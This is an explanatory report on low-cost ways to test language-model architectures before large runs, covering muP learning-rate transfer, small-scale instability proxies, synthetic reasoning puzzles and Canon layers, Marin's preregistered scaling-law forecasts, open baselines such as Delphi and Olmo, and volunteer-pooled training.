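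A search over three training settings costs about $14,000 with runs of 10^20 operations and $144 million with runs of 10^24. The cheap search would be enough if the best settings stayed the same as a model grew, but in an ordinary network they change. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues trained small networks with 256 to 8,192 units per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten across that range.

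A network with one hidden layer of n units shows why. Its output is the sum of n products u × v × x, where x is the input, u is a unit's input weight and v is its output weight. In the standard set-up, u and v start with random signs and magnitudes of around 1 and 1/√n, so the products mostly cancel. One training step moves every v by θu, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate. That adds n terms of θu²x to the output, all with the same sign, so the output moves by about θnx. In this simplified case, a θ that is right for 256 units is 32 times too large for 8,192.

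The remedy, called the maximal update parametrization (muP), starts v at around 1/n and divides its learning rate by n, so one step moves the output by about θx at any width. Real networks need a similar correction in every layer, and in a transformer muP also divides the attention scores by the number of entries in a query instead of by the square root of that number. An engineer can then tune a narrow model and copy the settings to a wide one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run.

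The theory covers only width. The group relied on experiments with transformers for depth, batch size and training length. Settings such as dropout and weight decay do not carry over. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested transformers with up to ten billion parameters and found that the method gave near-optimal learning rates in most but not all cases.

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, tried muP for fitting scaling laws and judged it "not worth it compared to our heuristic version", according to its *Selected Experiment Reports*. Marin's 2026 model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes a recipe with a related rule that also lowers the learning rate for longer training runs. The rate for a run on 600 billion tokens is about a fifth of the rate for a run on 2.5 billion.

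A new architecture needs its own version of the rule, derived from how each new operation behaves as the model widens. Leena Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues showed in 2024 that muP fails for state-space models such as Mamba, and derived a rule that works for them. A group that applies the transformer's rule to a new design may make it perform worse in larger runs and mistake that for a flatter scaling curve. To guard against this, the group can sweep the learning rate at three or four widths and check that the best value stays the same. Nobody outside the large companies can do that check near the frontier, because it would take the same large-scale sweep that muP is meant to avoid.

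### Provoking large-scale failures in small models

A large run can become unstable even with good settings. Besides the runaway attention scores already described, *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* used high learning rates to reproduce a second failure in small models, in which the model's raw output scores drift away from the log probabilities they should match. In two cases, the researchers used the growth of activations and gradients with model size or learning rate to predict an instability before it emerged.

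Marin used a similar method in 2026 while preparing a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its optimizer keeps the overall size of most weight matrices fixed, and the team wanted to do the same for the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that a small test looked fine, with the largest gradient spike about 6 times the median. When the team raised the table's learning rate by 20%, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and at 40% it was about 700 times. The team then excluded the table from the scheme. Each of these tests used 9 × 10^18 operations, or about $20 of compute.

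Dial worried most about faults that nobody had thought to look for. In the month before launch, the team ran as many experiments as the hardware allowed and looked through the plots by hand. They found a numerical error that made the output matrix collapse roughly once in 10,000 steps, in about one run out of ten, so a single short trial would probably have missed it.

Short trials can miss problems that appear later in training, as happened with an earlier Marin model. The team reused the recipe from its 8-billion-parameter model for one with 32 billion. The larger model trained as expected for about 70,000 steps, but with many more loss spikes than the smaller model or short trials at 70 billion parameters, according to Marin's retrospective. Training then became unstable, and the team had to change the architecture mid-run, mainly by adding QK-Norm.

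A learning-rate sweep might also have exposed the problem with HybridNorm, which failed at three billion parameters in Tencent's tests soon after the learning rate peaked. Testing higher rates on a 1.2-billion-parameter model would have cost a few hundred dollars. The sweep might not have exposed DeepSeek's problem with hyper-connections, which came from amplification across many layers, so a proxy for that failure needs a deep model as well as a high learning rate.

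Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, is a large public example of a model screened this way before its full training run. That run finished, but nobody can tell whether it would have failed without the fixes, and a run of 10^26 operations would be 40 times larger.

### Puzzles in place of text

Small models trained on ordinary text use most of their capacity on common words and facts, so their scores may not show a difference in reasoning ability between two designs. Some researchers therefore train tiny models on artificial puzzles that each isolate one skill. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), by Michael Poli and colleagues, uses six puzzles, including recalling a value that followed a given key earlier in the sequence, copying selected items and memorizing fixed facts. The group also trained more than 500 language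 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that designs with better puzzle scores tended to have lower loss for the same compute.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, built five puzzles while at Meta. One of them, Depo, tests how many steps of reasoning a model can do without writing out the intermediate steps. The input lists links in jumbled order, such as Cat→Dan, Ann→Bob, Dan→Ann and Bob→Cat, followed by a question such as who comes three steps after Ann. The model has to answer "Dan" immediately, without first writing "Bob" and "Cat". The real puzzles have up to 375 items with 8 steps, or up to 125 items with 16 steps, and a program can generate as many examples as training needs.

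Models with fewer than 100 million parameters were large enough to show differences between the designs. Transformers and Gated DeltaNet did best at reasoning. Mamba-2 stored facts well but reasoned poorly. Gated linear attention, which has the simplest memory of the linear designs, did worst.

The puzzles also led to a new component, the Canon layer, which adds to each token's representation a weighted sum of that representation and those of the three tokens before it. Using Canon layers throughout a transformer adds at most 0.15% to its parameters, and means attention doesn't have to fetch information from the adjacent word. With them, gated linear attention went from one step to four on the reasoning puzzle and overtook Mamba-2. Allen-Zhu concluded that much of the extra machinery in Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet might only be mixing neighbouring tokens.

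Ordinary training at a scale that universities can afford could not confirm this. Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, cost about $1,800 each at the H800 price. At that scale, changing the random starting weights and data order moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%, which was more than most differences between designs.

### The same designs on real text

Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) tested the predictions with 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter run took about 4.8 × 10^22 operations and cost roughly $100,000, close to what the formula gives. Allen-Zhu trained each model at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter results, using the best learning rate for each task. Every linear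 design already included its own short convolution, which mixes nearby tokens. The "GLA5" and "GDN2" models are Allen-Zhu's improved versions of gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet.

| Design | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | With Canon layers | Questions about a supplied text | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 67.7 | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
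| GLA5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 62.1 |

The puzzles correctly predicted the main ranking of the linear designs. With Canon layers, the simplest linear design finished within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet at every size and ahead of Mamba-2. Canon layers also improved the transformer in all eight pairs that shared a size, token budget and learning rate. If they made no difference, the chance of winning all eight would be about 1 in 256. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary transformer's final score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 28% fewer tokens. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, though measured on one benchmark and not on loss.

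One prediction based on the puzzles was that Canon layers never hurt performance, but adding them lowered Mamba-2's MMLU score by 2 to 3 points at 1.3 billion parameters.

The most distinctive prediction drawn from the puzzles, that transformers reason more deeply than linear models, remains unchecked. Allen-Zhu gave every model three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing scores 33%, and no model reliably did better. The transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but the advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts. Allen-Zhu takes this as evidence that real training at this size is too imprecise a test and that the puzzles are a better one. That may be right, but a puzzle can't show that a skill matters in a real model if real models of the tested size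 don't have it.

The retrieval results are more useful to a developer today. Every linear model scored below the transformers of its size when asked for a single birth year buried in 500 tokens of unrelated text, even where it beat them on standard benchmarks. MiniMax found the weaknesses of its linear-attention hybrid only after building a very large one, whereas a short retrieval test like this takes almost no compute. The test would need to be repeated on hybrids, because Allen-Zhu's linear models have no full-attention layers, while one in eight layers in MiniMax's hybrid used full attention.

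Two large models have since adopted short convolutions similar to Canon layers: one from Marin and Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Inkling has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, assuming the usual six operations per active parameter for each of its 45 trillion tokens. This shows that a model with these convolutions can be trained at close to frontier scale. Testing whether the gain of 1.4 holds there would require training the same model without them.

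### Forecasts registered before the run

A scaling law fitted to small runs predicts how good a large model will be, whereas puzzle scores only rank designs. A developer can test the forecast by publishing it before the large run starts. Otherwise, the developer could easily try several formulas afterwards and report the one that fits.

Marin does this routinely. David Hall and Percy Liang started the project at Stanford in 2024, and the nonprofit Open Athena now employs its ten full-time staff. For a series of dense models called Delphi, the team trained models of several sizes at each compute budget, fitted a formula to the small runs and used it to register a forecast for the largest. The largest run used about 300 times as much compute as the runs used to make the forecast.

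| Model | Operations | Tokens per active parameter | Final loss against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | 1 × 10^23 | 24 | Within 0.2% |
| Mixture of experts, 129 billion, 16 billion active | 1 × 10^23 | 63 | Within 1% |
| Snowball, 67 billion, 2 billion active | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5,000 | Within 1% |

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a loss of 2.252 for the 129-billion-parameter model and that the run reached a lower loss. These forecasts are good for planning a run, but comparing architectures takes more precision. Suppose designs A and B from the earlier example share a loss floor of 1.9, which Gundlach and colleagues estimated for their data. B's total loss is 0.42% lower than A's at 10^23 operations and 0.92% lower at 10^25. Forecasts with errors of 0.2% would be just precise enough to distinguish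 the two designs, but forecasts with errors of 1% would not, unless the errors for the two designs were in the same direction and of similar size.

A forecast can also replace an expensive baseline run. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, estimates the 129-billion-parameter model's gain over the dense Delphi recipe at 6.7 times in theory and 3.6 times on the chips Marin used. The largest Delphi run used 10^23 operations, and a dense model that matched the mixture-of-experts one would need about 6.7 × 10^23. The figure of 6.7 therefore depends on extending the dense curve well past its last point, but the forecast saved Marin a baseline run that would have cost about $1.5 million.

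In August 2026, Marin began training its 535-billion-parameter model on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, paid for by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang. Marin published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard collection of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Hall wrote in early September that the run was matching its predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens.

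This run is a weaker test of forecasting than the Delphi run, because the team kept improving the model as it trained. Dial lists two changes to the mix of training data and two extensions of the input length. Any of these changes could explain a result better than the forecast, which Open Athena described in advance as a lower bound on performance.

The run also shows how forecasting can favour familiar designs. Dial writes that an architecture far from those of the two earlier mixture-of-experts models could not have relied on the evidence that those models train stably, so a new design needed a larger advantage to be worth including. Marin had a fixed December deadline and one chance to use the chips.

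### Where forecasts go wrong

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that training every small model on the same number of tokens per parameter, as many groups do, is risky. The usual formula for loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss floor. If D is always 20N and α and β are nearly equal, as they often are, the last two terms merge into (A + B/20^α)/N^α. The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately, so very different pairs of values fit equally well.

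Forecasts at 20 tokens per parameter still hold despite this, but forecasts for a model like Snowball, with 5,000 tokens per parameter, may not. Companies often train models on many more tokens per parameter than the ratio that minimizes training cost, because a smaller model costs less to serve. An architecture that wins on a ladder with one fixed ratio might therefore lose in the models companies want to sell. The remedy is to train several model sizes at each compute budget, as Marin did for Delphi, and to do so for both designs.

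The error bars on a forecast can mislead too. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi used simulated scaling data and found that standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the range of the fit. Dropping the largest of the small runs to save money can also make forecasts worse. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* forecasts the loss on mathematical text when Delphi models continue training. Its forecasts got worse as the analysis left out the largest of the small runs, and then the fit collapsed.

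Task scores are harder to forecast than loss. Below about 10^21 operations, Marin's models score near chance on many benchmarks, so the team first predicts the probability a model gives to correct answers, which improves smoothly. It then converts that probability to accuracy with a curve fitted to other groups' models. The curve may not suit a new design such as sigmoid attention, which came close to the baseline on loss in Tencent's tests but scored far worse on the tasks. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* predicts accuracy directly from the training budget, but only for budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in the fit.

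If Marin's method could still forecast across a 300-fold gap in compute at larger sizes, a forecast for 10^26 operations would need runs of up to about 3 × 10^23, at roughly $750,000 each. That is far cheaper than training a matched pair at the frontier. But the Delphi forecast, the most accurate public one, stops at 10^23 operations and was for a conventional transformer. Marin also forecasts only one model at a time. A more direct test of this method would be to register a forecast of the gap between a new design and its baseline, then train both.

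### Open models that outsiders can change

An outsider can save half the compute for a matched pair by reusing someone else's baseline, if its data, code and settings are all public, not just its weights. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes how Marin logs the settings, code versions, data and results of every experiment. Marin's records include ideas that didn't work, which companies rarely publish.

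The Delphi models are especially useful for testing an architecture with less compute. Their training compute ranges from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. At 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23, Marin released several copies trained with different random seeds, so outsiders can see how much the results vary by chance, which they could not afford to measure themselves. A group with a new attention method could train it on the same text and compare it with the published curve. One run costs about $700 at 3 × 10^20 operations, $22,500 at 10^22 and $225,000 at 10^23. The group would still have to tune its own design. It should also retrain a small Delphi model first, because Tencent's identical baselines differed by 0.015 in loss on two kinds of chip.

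Others have already used Marin's openness in this way. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compares 255 models trained with Marin's code at 10^18 to 10^20 operations and finds that scaling helps some subjects and kinds of text more than others. An architecture's average loss could hide similar uneven gains.

The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models are also open from data to weights, and the institute has used them to try a different design. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which Gated DeltaNet replaces most of the attention layers. It performs about as well as Nvidia's Nemotron-H 8B, which was trained on 2.5 times as many tokens, and Falcon-H1, which was trained on twice as many. Those models used different data and recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. Based on the token ratios, the run took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations,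 or $570,000 of compute. A well-funded university group could afford to repeat it with one component changed.

The institute also offered a theoretical argument for mixing the two kinds of layer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a proof that the hybrid can compute things that models with only one kind of layer can't, although part of the proof relies on an unproven conjecture. Proofs like this need no compute, but they show what a design could represent, not what a model will learn in training. Allen-Zhu makes this objection forcefully, pointing to elaborate mechanisms that seem to learn little more than simple ones.

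Apertus, the Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, took even more compute to train, about 6 × 10^24 operations. Its developers published the training code and data recipe. They used a new activation function but did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model with an older one for comparison. An outsider would need roughly $14 million to train that second model.

Open projects are now building the software for larger tests. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes Ai2's new code for training mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers a 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. Arcee checked the architecture, data and training recipe on two smaller models in the same family as it scaled up.

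Hardware still limits testing at these sizes. Training a 535-billion-parameter model takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter before counting any working data, so at least 44 B200 chips are needed just to hold it, according to figures in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026). Marin's method of spreading the experts across chips also dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments, because each expert could accept only a fixed number of tokens. Two designs that drop tokens at different rates would be hard to compare fairly, and a small run on one chip would not reveal the problem.

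A public baseline is also weaker than a company's. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that, after post-training, Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. A component that improves Marin's recipe might overlap with something a leading company already uses. No public baseline exists at 10^25 operations or above, so an outsider who wants a comparison at that scale has to pay to train both the baseline and the new model.

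### Training over the internet

Volunteers can train a model together by pooling their chips, but home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre, and contributors join and leave during training. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each participant only one, so the machines exchange less data and nobody holds all the weights. With this method, 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days.

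That run used about 2.6 × 10^22 operations. Around 30 rented H800s could have done the same work in the same time for about $58,000. At this pool's pace, a run of 10^25 operations would take more than 40 years.

The larger effort is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train. Earlier pooled runs, at 10 and 40 billion parameters, were open only to approved participants. Training a dense model the size of Covenant-72B takes about 4.3 × 10^23 operations per trillion tokens, which is well beyond most university budgets. Covenant-72B was competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, though the models differed in data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of training tokens.

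None of these pooled runs compared two architectures. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange, because the second model would train on a different set of machines, and methods for saving bandwidth might suit one design better than the other. Mixture-of-experts models would probably be at the greatest disadvantage, since their chips have to exchange tokens constantly.

Volunteers could be more useful on the lowest rung of the ladder, where runs don't need to exchange data. A run of 10^20 operations takes one H100 about five days, so 70 volunteers with one H100 each could finish the rung, including tuning and repeated seeds, in under a week. Consumer cards are slower, but they could handle the smaller runs that Marin and others use to fit scaling curves.
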